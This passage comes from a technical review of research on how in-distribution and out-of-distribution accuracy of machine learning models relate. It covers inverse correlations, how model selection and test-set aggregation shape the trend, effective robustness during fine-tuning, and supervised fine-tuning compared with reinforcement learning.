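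They also found inverse patterns in earlier publications, which the original researchers had often not mentioned. Gokhale and colleagues had tested language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task known for shortcuts in its training data. On three benchmarks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. In the same group's question-answering experiments, where the shifts were milder, the two rose together. Plots by Ramé and colleagues have a bell shape, with OOD accuracy highest at an intermediate ID accuracy.

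### How one more feature can lower one loss and raise the other

Teney and colleagues use a linear model to show how an inverse correlation can arise. A model must predict a number *y* from two kinds of feature. Invariant features *x* help to determine *y* in the same way everywhere:

*y* = γ·*x* + noise.

Spurious features *s* are noisy copies of *y*:

*s* = *y* + α × noise.

The factor α sets how noisy the copies are, and it differs between the ID and OOD data. The model is a linear regression fitted to the ID data, and its loss is the mean squared error. They prove that adding one more spurious feature to this model lowers its ID loss, because the feature carries extra information about *y*. It also raises the OOD loss if α differs enough between the two distributions.

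The simplest case has one feature of each kind, γ = 1, and all noise terms with variance 1. A regression that uses only *x* predicts *y* = *x* and has a loss of 1 on both distributions. If the regression also uses *s*, with α = 1 on the ID data, the best prediction is the average (*x* + *s*)/2, and the ID loss drops to 0.5. On OOD data, the same regression has a loss of (1 + α²)/4, where α is the OOD value.

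- If α² is 2 on the OOD data, the loss is 0.75. The spurious feature is less reliable than before but still helps, and both losses improve together.
- If α² is 3, the loss is 1 and the feature makes no difference.
- If α² is 9, the loss is 2.5. The model with the lower ID loss has by far the higher OOD loss.

The same two models thus produce a rising or a falling relation depending on the size of the shift. This fits the informal ordering of Teney and colleagues, who arrange the plot shapes by shift size and place falling lines between vertical strips and flat lines.

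More ID data would not help in this example. The average (*x* + *s*)/2 is the best possible predictor for the ID distribution, so a model trained on unlimited ID examples would still learn it. Similarly, Teney and colleagues point out that if a class in a real dataset appears mostly against one background, a larger sample from the same source has the same imbalance.

The theorem shows only that a trade-off is possible, not how often real features change enough to cause one. Teney and colleagues regard their observations on real data as their main contribution.

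### What selection by ID accuracy removes

Many studies plot only the best models from a larger set, and "best" usually means highest ID accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, made the choice of selection rule explicit. They built DomainBed, a software suite for comparing methods that train on data from several sources, or domains, and then face a new one. DomainBed offers three rules:

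- Training-domain validation sets aside part of the data from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the combined set. This is selection by ID accuracy.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with each training domain held out in turn, measures accuracy on the missing domain, and picks the settings with the best average.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown.

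They trained 45,900 networks and applied all three rules. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colours relate to the label differently in each domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) | ERM, mean of seven datasets (%) | IRM, mean of seven datasets (%) |
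|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM appears to have no advantage on Colored MNIST when models are selected by ID accuracy, but it leads by almost 12 points when they are selected on the test domain. The search had produced much more robust IRM models that selection by ID accuracy missed. On most of the other datasets, the selection method made little difference. ERM on Office-Home, for example, scored 67.5% with selection by ID accuracy and 67.1% with selection on the test domain, though on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita it rose from 47.2% to 52.7%.

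These figures may understate how much ID selection can reduce test-domain accuracy. To limit access to the test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let the oracle compare only the final checkpoints of 20 runs per method. This ruled out early stopping, and the number of epochs produced the falling pattern on Camelyon17. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes checkpoints that had high accuracy on training-domain validation data but did poorly on the test domain, and attributes the poor selection to spurious correlations in the validation data.

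Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ID selection beat leave-one-domain-out validation, but they did not declare it the right rule. They asked the inventors of each method to specify how to select its models. Teney and colleagues object when later studies adopt ID selection and then draw conclusions about the relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

One of their two examples is a comparison of backbones, the pretrained networks that supply a classifier's features. In *Back-to-Bones*, Angarano, Martini and colleagues (2024) report that a backbone's accuracy in large-scale classification on a single domain correlates linearly with its ability to generalise to new domains, and that ERM with a modern backbone outperforms recent specialised methods. Teney and colleagues, responding to a 2022 version, point out that the study selected models by training-domain validation and trained them all for the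 same large number of epochs. This setup could not reveal the benefit of any method that requires giving up some ID accuracy or stopping early.

This criticism weakens the claim about specialised methods more than the claim about backbones. The reported correlation is with accuracy in large-scale classification, but the fine-tuned models were selected by their validation accuracy. Selecting them this way does not directly narrow the range of large-scale classification accuracy.

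The other example is *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six locations, made with an image generator. Each breed appears with particular backgrounds in the training data, and the pairings change in the test data. Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods on six versions of the task, after tuning the settings for validation accuracy on the training domains. ID accuracy was 98–99% for every method, OOD accuracy ranged from 42% to 84%, and they reported no correlation between the two. Teney and colleagues accept that the statement is factually correct but call it misleading, because an experiment in which ID accuracy varied by only one percentage point could hardly have found a correlation.

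They are right about the design, but the missing part of the plot would not necessarily show a falling line. In the easiest version of the task, a breed's usual background appears in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in the other, and the remaining pictures all share a neutral background. If the two sets are equally large, a classifier that used only the background would classify 92% of ID pictures correctly from the usual backgrounds and a quarter of the remaining 8% by guessing, for an ID accuracy of about 94%. Its OOD accuracy would be zero, because each test background is the usual one for a different breed. Adding this classifier to the plot would produce a rising relation.

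Models can also fall within a narrow range of ID accuracy without being selected for it. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, trained networks to imitate classical algorithms on small graphs and tested them on larger ones. On the task of finding the nodes whose removal splits a graph, every architecture reached 100% ID accuracy, while OOD accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%. On a related task, OOD accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% with further training after ID accuracy was already almost perfect. ID accuracy is useless for choosing among such models because the ID task is too easy to separate them. Further training had the opposite effect on Camelyon17, so stopping early does not improve robustness in general.

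### How much a narrow range weakens a correlation

Statisticians know the effect of a thin slice as range restriction, and in a simple case its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose that OOD accuracy is a straight-line function of ID accuracy with slope *b*, plus random scatter with standard deviation σ. If the ID accuracies in the full set of models have standard deviation *s*, the correlation between the two accuracies is

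*r* = *bs* / √(*b*²*s*² + σ²).

Now keep only models from a narrower band of ID accuracy, so that the standard deviation shrinks from *s* to *us*, where *u* is a fraction below 1. The slope and the scatter remain the same, because the selection used only ID accuracy. Replacing *s* with *us*, and dividing the top and bottom by √(*b*²*s*² + σ²), gives the new correlation

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

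If a strong inverse correlation of *r* = −0.8 is combined with a selection that cuts the ID spread to a fifth (*u* = 0.2), the numerator is −0.16, the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.0256) ≈ 0.62, and *r*′ is about −0.26. The line then explains under 7% of the variation in OOD accuracy, down from 64%. With 20 independent models, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.26 would run from about −0.63 to +0.21, so a researcher could not rule out a rising relation. Excluding zero from the interval would take roughly 60 models.

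The formula also applies to rising lines, but very tight lines stay fairly tight when the ID range is restricted. A line with an R² of 0.99, like those Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, would still have an R² of about 0.80 if the ID spread shrank to a fifth of its original size. Range restriction therefore hides loose relations more than tight ones, and most of the inverse patterns in the literature are loose.

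Under these assumptions, selection can weaken a correlation but cannot reverse it. In practice, test-set noise weakens it further once the remaining differences in ID accuracy are about as small as the noise. If the relation is curved, selection can also create a trend. Where OOD accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, as it did for some of the diverse classifiers on Camelyon17, a researcher will find a rising line by plotting only models before the peak, or a falling line by plotting only models after it. Either line would be a spurious trend if the researcher presented it as the relation for the whole task.

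### Objections and replies

The falling pattern among ordinary classifiers on Camelyon17 is small. Teney and colleagues show it in close-up plots whose axes span only about two percentage points of ID accuracy and two of OOD accuracy. The close-ups use the OOD validation set, whereas the main plots use the OOD test set. A developer would gain a percentage point or two by choosing the best epoch, but the choice among the ten pretrained networks matters far more.

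The pattern is small but could still be real. The classifiers were all tested on the same images, so chance differences between images largely cancel when the classifiers are compared, and the pattern had the same direction in nearly all ten networks. But the 1,000 classifiers share only ten sets of features, so they are far from 1,000 independent observations. The ten networks were also tested on the same OOD images, so their agreement does not show that the pattern would recur with tissue from another hospital.

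The clearest Camelyon17 patterns come from classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained to differ from one another. They chose the weight of 10 and the 24 copies because these gave a wide range of ID accuracies. That range helps make a trend visible without fixing its direction, but ordinary training would not produce many of the plotted models. Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only ERM models, so results from the diverse classifiers cannot refute it.

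In replies to reviewers, Teney and colleagues argue that an inverse correlation depends mainly on the data and the set of possible models, and much less on the training method. On this view, the diversity loss is a way to search for models, and it shows that the same frozen features support classifiers with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy, whether or not ERM would produce them. They preferred it to existing domain generalisation methods because each of those would have favoured particular kinds of solution.

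The experiments also used only linear classifiers on one layer, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the trade-off. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from intermediate layers often generalise substantially better than those from the penultimate layer, which the final classifier normally uses. A trade-off among last-layer classifiers may therefore be avoidable within the same network. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods on Camelyon17, which add knowledge about the task, exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. They also did not apply the diversity loss to whole networks, because it would have required too much computation.

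Waterbirds is poor evidence about natural shifts because its designers built in a spurious feature and reversed it in the test data. Measuring worst-group accuracy makes a trade-off even more likely, because a model can gain average accuracy by improving on the large groups while getting worse on a small one. CivilComments uses the same kind of score. Without these two datasets, the evidence from the additional experiments is mainly the clear trade-off on WildTime-arXiv and the slight one on Yearbook.

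In their replies to reviewers, Teney and colleagues address such doubts by separating two claims. A few sound examples are enough to show that inverse correlations exist in real data, but a study would need broad coverage of datasets and models to show that they are absent or rare enough to ignore. They make only the first claim and write that the frequency of inverse correlations is difficult to estimate. When a reviewer objected that earlier work had never claimed that the correlation was always positive, Teney and colleagues agreed about the experiments but pointed to the advice based on them, such as the suggestion that developers could focus on a single metric. A study that discards models on the assumption that the correlation is positive cannot then use its own data to test that assumption.

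There is good evidence that falling patterns exist among ordinary models, since both Camelyon17 and WildTime-arXiv contain real data and show them. There is much weaker evidence that these patterns are common. Four of the five additional datasets show them, but even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%. The datasets come from a literature that collects difficult shifts, and the four cases include trade-offs that Teney and colleagues describe as small.

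The direct evidence that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because of the models they chose comes from one dataset, Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues took a set of models that showed the falling pattern there and reproduced the vertical strip by removing some of them. They did not test whether adding early checkpoints and more seeds would bend any of the rising lines that Wenzel and colleagues found on OfficeHome, DomainNet and FMoW. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues did plot every epoch, and their line remained straight.

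## The view that the test data, not the models, produce the trend

If a trend stays linear no matter how densely researchers sample the models, the test set may be producing it. OOD accuracy is an average over test examples, so it can rise while accuracy on some examples falls. Suppose 80% of an OOD test set belongs to group A and 20% to group B. If a better model raises accuracy on A from 60% to 80% but lowers it on B from 50% to 30%, overall OOD accuracy still rises from 58% to 70%.

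Two teams led by Olawale Salaudeen developed this idea in 2025. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines whether common benchmarks can expose reliance on spurious features at all. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* looks within the test sets for examples on which more accurate models do worse.

### When a shift can expose a spurious feature

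The benchmark paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same four researchers, states such a condition in words: the relation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or the feature must become a sufficiently noisier signal of the label.

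The direction of the trend depends on whether the feature still helps on the OOD data, as in the regression example of Teney and colleagues. Suppose that two models have to tell cows from camels. One uses the animal's shape and is right on 80% of pictures, both ID and OOD. The other uses the background, grass or sand, and is right on 90% of ID pictures. If the background model is right on 85% of OOD pictures, it is also the more accurate model OOD, and the line rises. If it is right on only 60%, it is 20 points less accurate than the shape model OOD, and the relation is inverse even though the background still predicts the label better than chance.

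Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not penalise models for relying on the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean almost the opposite.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They then audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists DomainBed and WILDS as the sources of the audited datasets and reports that the team also found spurious features to be a concern in the text dataset CivilComments. Based on the few datasets that pass, the team recommends looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a feature and the label.

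This matters in medicine. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, described to Stanford HAI a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from images in which many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss the patients who have not been treated yet. If the OOD images come from another hospital where treated patients are just as common, the test will not reveal the problem.

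If a suitable shift always removes the line, the audit can show that a benchmark with a line lacks such a shift. It cannot show that a benchmark without a line has a suitable shift, because the line may be missing for other reasons. On Camelyon17, for example, near-identical test images may have blurred it.

The trend can also depend on which models are in the testbed. In the cow example, a model that recognises shapes better is more accurate both in distribution and OOD. If the models differ greatly in this skill but only a little in their use of the background, the testbed will show a rising line even when the background matches the label in just 60% of OOD pictures. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found an R² of about 0.4 for models trained to convergence, whereas the 944 models in the aggregation paper give 0.98 and 0.64 on two unseen hospitals.

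### How OODSelect chooses examples

Salaudeen and colleagues call their search method OODSelect. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy. The vision models range from AlexNet to vision transformers and the text models from BERT to GPT-2, with varied pretraining and hyperparameters.
2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
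3. Fix the number *S* of OOD examples to keep.
4. Find the *S* examples for which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the kept examples, both on probit axes, is lowest.

Nobody could try every subset in step 4, since there are more than 10^1,400 ways to choose 1,500 of the 6,122 OOD photographs in Terra Incognita. OODSelect instead gives each example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

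correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)².

The second term penalises weights that do not add up to *S*. The method keeps all the models and does not change their ID accuracies, so any change in the trend comes from the choice of test examples.

Salaudeen and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak and recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table lists that subset for each dataset. In the chest X-ray task, models trained on four collections classify whether OOD images from a fifth show any abnormal finding. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of outliers.

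| OOD data | Models | Correlation, full OOD set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe images | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
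| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have an inverse subset that clearly exceeds half the OOD set. CivilComments might have one too, because no sizes were tested between 25,000 and 50,000, and the correlation was strongly positive at 50,000. Smaller subsets often have a stronger inverse correlation, such as −0.99 with 30,000 X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive trend in the preprint as "often" an artefact of pooling, but write in the published abstract that it "can be" one, which fits these uneven results better.

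They report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is broadly true for five of the table's seven rows, but the rank correlation is positive in the other two. On hospital 5, the largest subset with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 images, which is a tenth of the OOD set rather than two-fifths.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because a subset can include many examples that have no effect on the correlation. Suppose that, in a test set of 1,000 images, every model gives the same answer on 700, better models do better on 200, and better models do worse on 100. Accuracy on the full set rises as models improve. If the 200 are removed, accuracy on the remaining 800 images, 80% of the test set, falls as models improve, although only 100 images show any reversal. A subset of 77% therefore does not mean that better models fail on 77% of the X-rays. The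 correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls from model to model, not how many points it falls.

### Is the result circular?

If an analyst selects test examples because they give a negative correlation across a set of models, those models will show one even if they all answer at random. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues randomly split the models into three groups. They selected the examples using 60% of the models, picked the best configuration using another 20%, and computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. A correlation that came from random answers would disappear in the last group. The inverse correlations remained, so the models must share some tendency to succeed and fail on the same examples.

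A random split still leaves similar models on both sides, such as a ResNet-50 among the models used for selection and a ResNet-152 among the test models. In a stricter check, the team put each architecture family entirely on one side of the split, and the inverse correlations changed in strength but did not disappear. Their example is the chest X-ray task, which already had the strongest inverse pattern, so it is weaker evidence about PACS or VLCS.

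Random subsets of the OOD data kept a positive correlation once they were reasonably large, so using a smaller test set does not by itself reverse the trend. The images farthest from the ID data, as measured by CLIP, also often gave positive correlations, so distance from the ID data alone does not explain which examples reverse the trend.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. As a control, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that the most models got wrong, and they report that the correlation on these examples stays near zero. For many of the smaller subsets it is exactly 0.00, probably because every model fails on every example, so accuracy doesn't vary. But on hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest images have a rank correlation of −0.74, while the OODSelect subset of the same size has +0.26. So difficulty alone can produce some of the inverse pattern, perhaps because weak models sometimes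 guess a hard case correctly.

An inverse subset is not proof of a spurious feature, because wrong labels could have a similar effect. If a healthy lung is labeled "finding", a weak model may match the label by luck while a good model consistently fails to match it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* finds a related cause in training, where noisy data together with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the task) can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

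The team looked for meaning in the subsets and found that those of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, though some overlap is expected when the same search runs on the same table of answers. More informatively, the X-ray subset differed from the full OOD set in recorded sex, race, medical devices and one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, which appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. These differences are statistically clear in a sample of tens of thousands but too small to identify which cue misleads the models. For photographs, the team asked vision and language models to describe what set the chosen images apart. The models mentioned frost and motion blur for the wildlife pictures, but the team found the answers inconsistent.

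No comparable check exists for new images. OODSelect holds out models but not test examples, and it produces a list of images with no rule for recognising others like them, so a hospital could not use it to tell which new patients belong to the inverse group.

### Groups defined before the test

The circularity problem does not arise when researchers define the groups in advance. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 ERM models on each of six datasets with two subpopulations. The majority made up 90% of the ID data and the minority 10%, while the OOD data contained equal shares of both. Hence

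ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy,

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models lay along a curve they called a "moon shape". The curve was pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious feature (in one, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors) and faint in the three where the minority was only rare. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious feature bent the curve more. The shape also appeared among models trained for the same number of epochs and in networks trained from scratch, so it did not come from mixing training lengths or from pretraining.

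In some regions of the plots, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose. The two equations show how well an average can conceal this. If minority accuracy changes by *k* points for every point gained on the majority, the slope of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy is

(0.5 + 0.5*k*) / (0.9 + 0.1*k*).

With *k* = −0.5, a model that gains 10 points on the majority loses 5 on the minority, yet its ID accuracy rises by 8.5 points and its OOD accuracy by 2.5. The overall trend turns downward only when the minority loses more than the majority gains. This is stronger evidence for the aggregation argument than any OODSelect subset, although the researchers built the spurious features into some of these datasets.

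### One image at a time

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, divided the test data down to individual images. Using models at different stages of training, they estimated how likely a model of a given overall accuracy is to classify each image correctly. On many images this chance rises with overall accuracy, but on some it falls. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, which only the more accurate models detect, and this leads them away from the expected label. An ambiguous label causes the fall in this case, and Kaplun and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the others to ambiguity or label errors.

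They used these profiles to build CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images from CINIC-10. For standard models trained on CIFAR-10, a 20% improvement on the CIFAR-10 test set goes with a drop of nearly 20% on CIFAR-10-Neg. Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear rise on CINIC-10 as a whole, so the same dataset can produce either trend, depending on which images a researcher keeps. Choosing a subset does not always reverse the trend. When Kaplun and colleagues restricted ImageNetV2 to dogs, accuracy still rose closely with overall ImageNet accuracy.

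### How the test set limits the other two views

Under the aggregation argument, the lines reported by Miller and colleagues still describe average accuracy, but they don't show that harmful spurious features must be rare. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the reply that a relation which holds in aggregate is not spurious. They answer that broad benchmarks can carry the same social or historical bias in both training and test data, so a model that relies on this bias scores well overall but fails the people the bias misrepresents. Which measure matters depends on the use. If a clinic's patients resemble the full test set, the rising line is a fair guide to average accuracy there, but it may mislead a clinic that mostly sees patients from the inverse group. Likewise, an OODSelect subset's falling line would be a spurious trend if someone presented it as the relation for the whole dataset.

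The test set limits how far Teney and colleagues' sampling critique applies. In the cow example, when the background indicates the correct label in 85% of OOD pictures, every shift in a model's reliance from shape towards background raises both ID and OOD accuracy. Sampling more checkpoints, seeds or architectures would only add points to this rising line, because the test set contains no trade-off to reveal.

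However, the trend also depends on the models tested, and an image that reverses it for one population of models may not do so for another. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which match images to text, without training them on the ID data. On the OODSelect subsets, the correlations for these models were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The team warns against reading this as robustness, since both test sets are OOD for these models, or both may be familiar from pretraining. Kaplun and colleagues found far fewer images with falling accuracy for pretrained classifiers than for classifiers trained from scratch, even when the architecture and overall accuracy were the same.

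## Whether the checkpoint decides who looks robust

Part of the dispute is about whether training can move a model off the line. If OOD accuracy depends only on ID accuracy, more training moves a model along the line, and a researcher can plot any checkpoint. If training can also move a model off the line, two researchers who test the same run at different checkpoints may disagree about how robust it is. In the runs that Miller and colleagues and Baek and colleagues followed, networks trained from random initial weights stayed on the line throughout. Networks that start from pretrained weights can move off it.

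### Effective robustness that rises and fades

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Many of their models came from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets pretrained on one of three image collections: ImageNet, the much larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned BiT models on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned six ordinary ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. In most cases they averaged five runs.

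In all the pretrained models, effective robustness started near zero, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, almost none remained at the end. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer instead of the whole network, made little difference to this pattern.

Andreassen and colleagues tested one fine-tuned BiT model on two more OOD sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, while ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Effective robustness peaked and declined on both sets, but some remained at the end of training, whereas on ImageNetV2 it vanished. A final checkpoint can therefore look robust on one shift but not on another. The team could not explain why effective robustness vanished only on ImageNetV2.

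Randomly initialised versions of the same architectures never rose noticeably above the line. This agrees with the earlier runs from random weights and suggests those results do not extend to pretrained networks.

Effective robustness faded in these experiments even though ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline fit predicts. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNetV2. The published fit predicts about 57% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is about 5 points. If further training brings the model to 80% and 69%, the prediction is also about 69% and the effective robustness is gone. The later checkpoint is still 7 points more accurate on the shifted images, and most users would prefer it.

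Taori and colleagues found only a handful of effectively robust models among the 204 ImageNet models they tested. The loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning may help explain why such models seemed so rare, because a testbed of finished models includes each fine-tuned model only at the end of its run, when little effective robustness is left.

### How much of the peak comes from the measure

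The definition of effective robustness partly explains the rise and fall. The baseline fit lies below the diagonal, and the gap between them varies with ID accuracy. The table uses Andreassen and colleagues' fit for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, which has a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736 on logit axes.

| ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy predicted by the fit (%) | Effective robustness of a model that loses no accuracy (points) |
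|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 38.4 | 11.6 |
| 70 | 55.8 | 14.2 |
| 90 | 79.5 | 10.5 |
| 95 | 87.8 | 7.2 |
| 99 | 96.6 | 2.4 |

A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would thus appear to gain robustness until its ID accuracy reached about 70% and to lose it afterwards. To correct for this, Andreassen and colleagues recalculated effective robustness as a share of the distance to the diagonal. On that scale the peak disappeared, and the share mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The rise therefore comes largely from the measure, but the decline reflects a real loss of robustness.

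Randomly mixing the answers of a weak and a strong ordinary model can also put a classifier above the line, much as random guessing does. But mixing cannot explain the BiT model's result at its peak. Every model in the ImageNet testbed misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images, so any mixture of those models would too. The BiT model got 10% of these images right, or 237 images spread over 198 classes. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern.

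The BiT model at its peak also made different mistakes from the testbed models. It was unusually often right on examples that more accurate models got wrong, which violates the similarity condition that Mania and Sra assume to derive a linear trend. By the end of fine-tuning, its predictions had become more like those of the testbed models.

### What pretraining does and does not explain

Pretraining seems to be the source of this robustness, because the randomly initialised networks had none. When Andreassen and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on different fractions of JFT, peak effective robustness grew with the number of images and levelled off at about 32 million. They suspect it levelled off because the number of pretraining steps was fixed. More varied data also generally gave higher peaks. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k lost about a point of peak effective robustness on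 CIFAR-10.1 if they also trained on ordinary ImageNet before the final fine-tuning.

Models can even be effectively robust without any fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that a BiT model could classify ImageNet images directly. It was as effectively robust as CLIP used in the same way, though its ID accuracy was about 5 points lower. A CLIP model with a classifier fitted to ImageNet had no effective robustness. Pretraining seems to produce the robustness, and fitting the model to the new task seems to remove it. This would also explain why Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks fall on the same CIFAR-10 line as networks trained from scratch.

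Some results do not fully fit this account. The smallest BiT model's effective robustness peaked highest after pretraining on the smallest dataset, against the general trend. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness even in randomly initialised networks, so pretraining is not the only source of effective robustness.

The reason for the fade is less clear, but the network may be forgetting what it learned in pretraining. To test this, Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without these images, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. It was still 63% at the end of fine-tuning when they were included. But retaining that accuracy did not help the network keep its effective robustness, even when it saw 100 batches of ImageNet images for each batch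 from CIFAR-10.

Other attempts failed too:

- The team kept the pretrained output layer by matching CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's, and in one version penalised the layer's weights for moving away from their pretrained values.
- They started with the whole CIFAR-10 training set and gradually removed the easiest images, until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 remained in the last epoch.
- They switched to difficult images late in fine-tuning, which raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy.

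None of these methods combined high effective robustness with high ID accuracy.

A later experiment found no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in a pretrained network. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to fine-tune a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They trained it on one of the six image styles in DomainNet and tested it on the others throughout fine-tuning. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy, but resistance to deliberately altered images peaked and then fell. On another dataset, Caltech-256, this resistance reached about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%.

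This result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning a pretrained network must eventually reduce its OOD accuracy. It doesn't contradict Andreassen and colleagues, whose models also gained OOD accuracy while their effective robustness fell. We need a baseline fit for DomainNet to tell whether the transformer moved along the line or approached it from above.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

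The choice of checkpoint also matters in a current debate about language models. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, such as those an automatic checker marks correct.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. The training data used compass directions such as "north", and the OOD test used relative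 ones such as "left".

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, and used equal compute. The table shows OOD results as the share of games won or navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Shared starting checkpoint (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
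| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved OOD accuracy in all four cases, and more SFT reduced it, often drastically. The result was similar when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. On routes in new cities, RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

However, the starting checkpoint had already been through SFT, and it was much more accurate OOD than the model was after further SFT. The results therefore show that these models lost OOD accuracy during prolonged SFT, which is narrower than the claim that SFT memorises. Chu and colleagues did plot OOD accuracy throughout training, and found that the starting point mattered for RL too. RL without SFT failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards, and RL from a checkpoint with too much SFT could not restore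 OOD accuracy.

### What the final checkpoint leaves out

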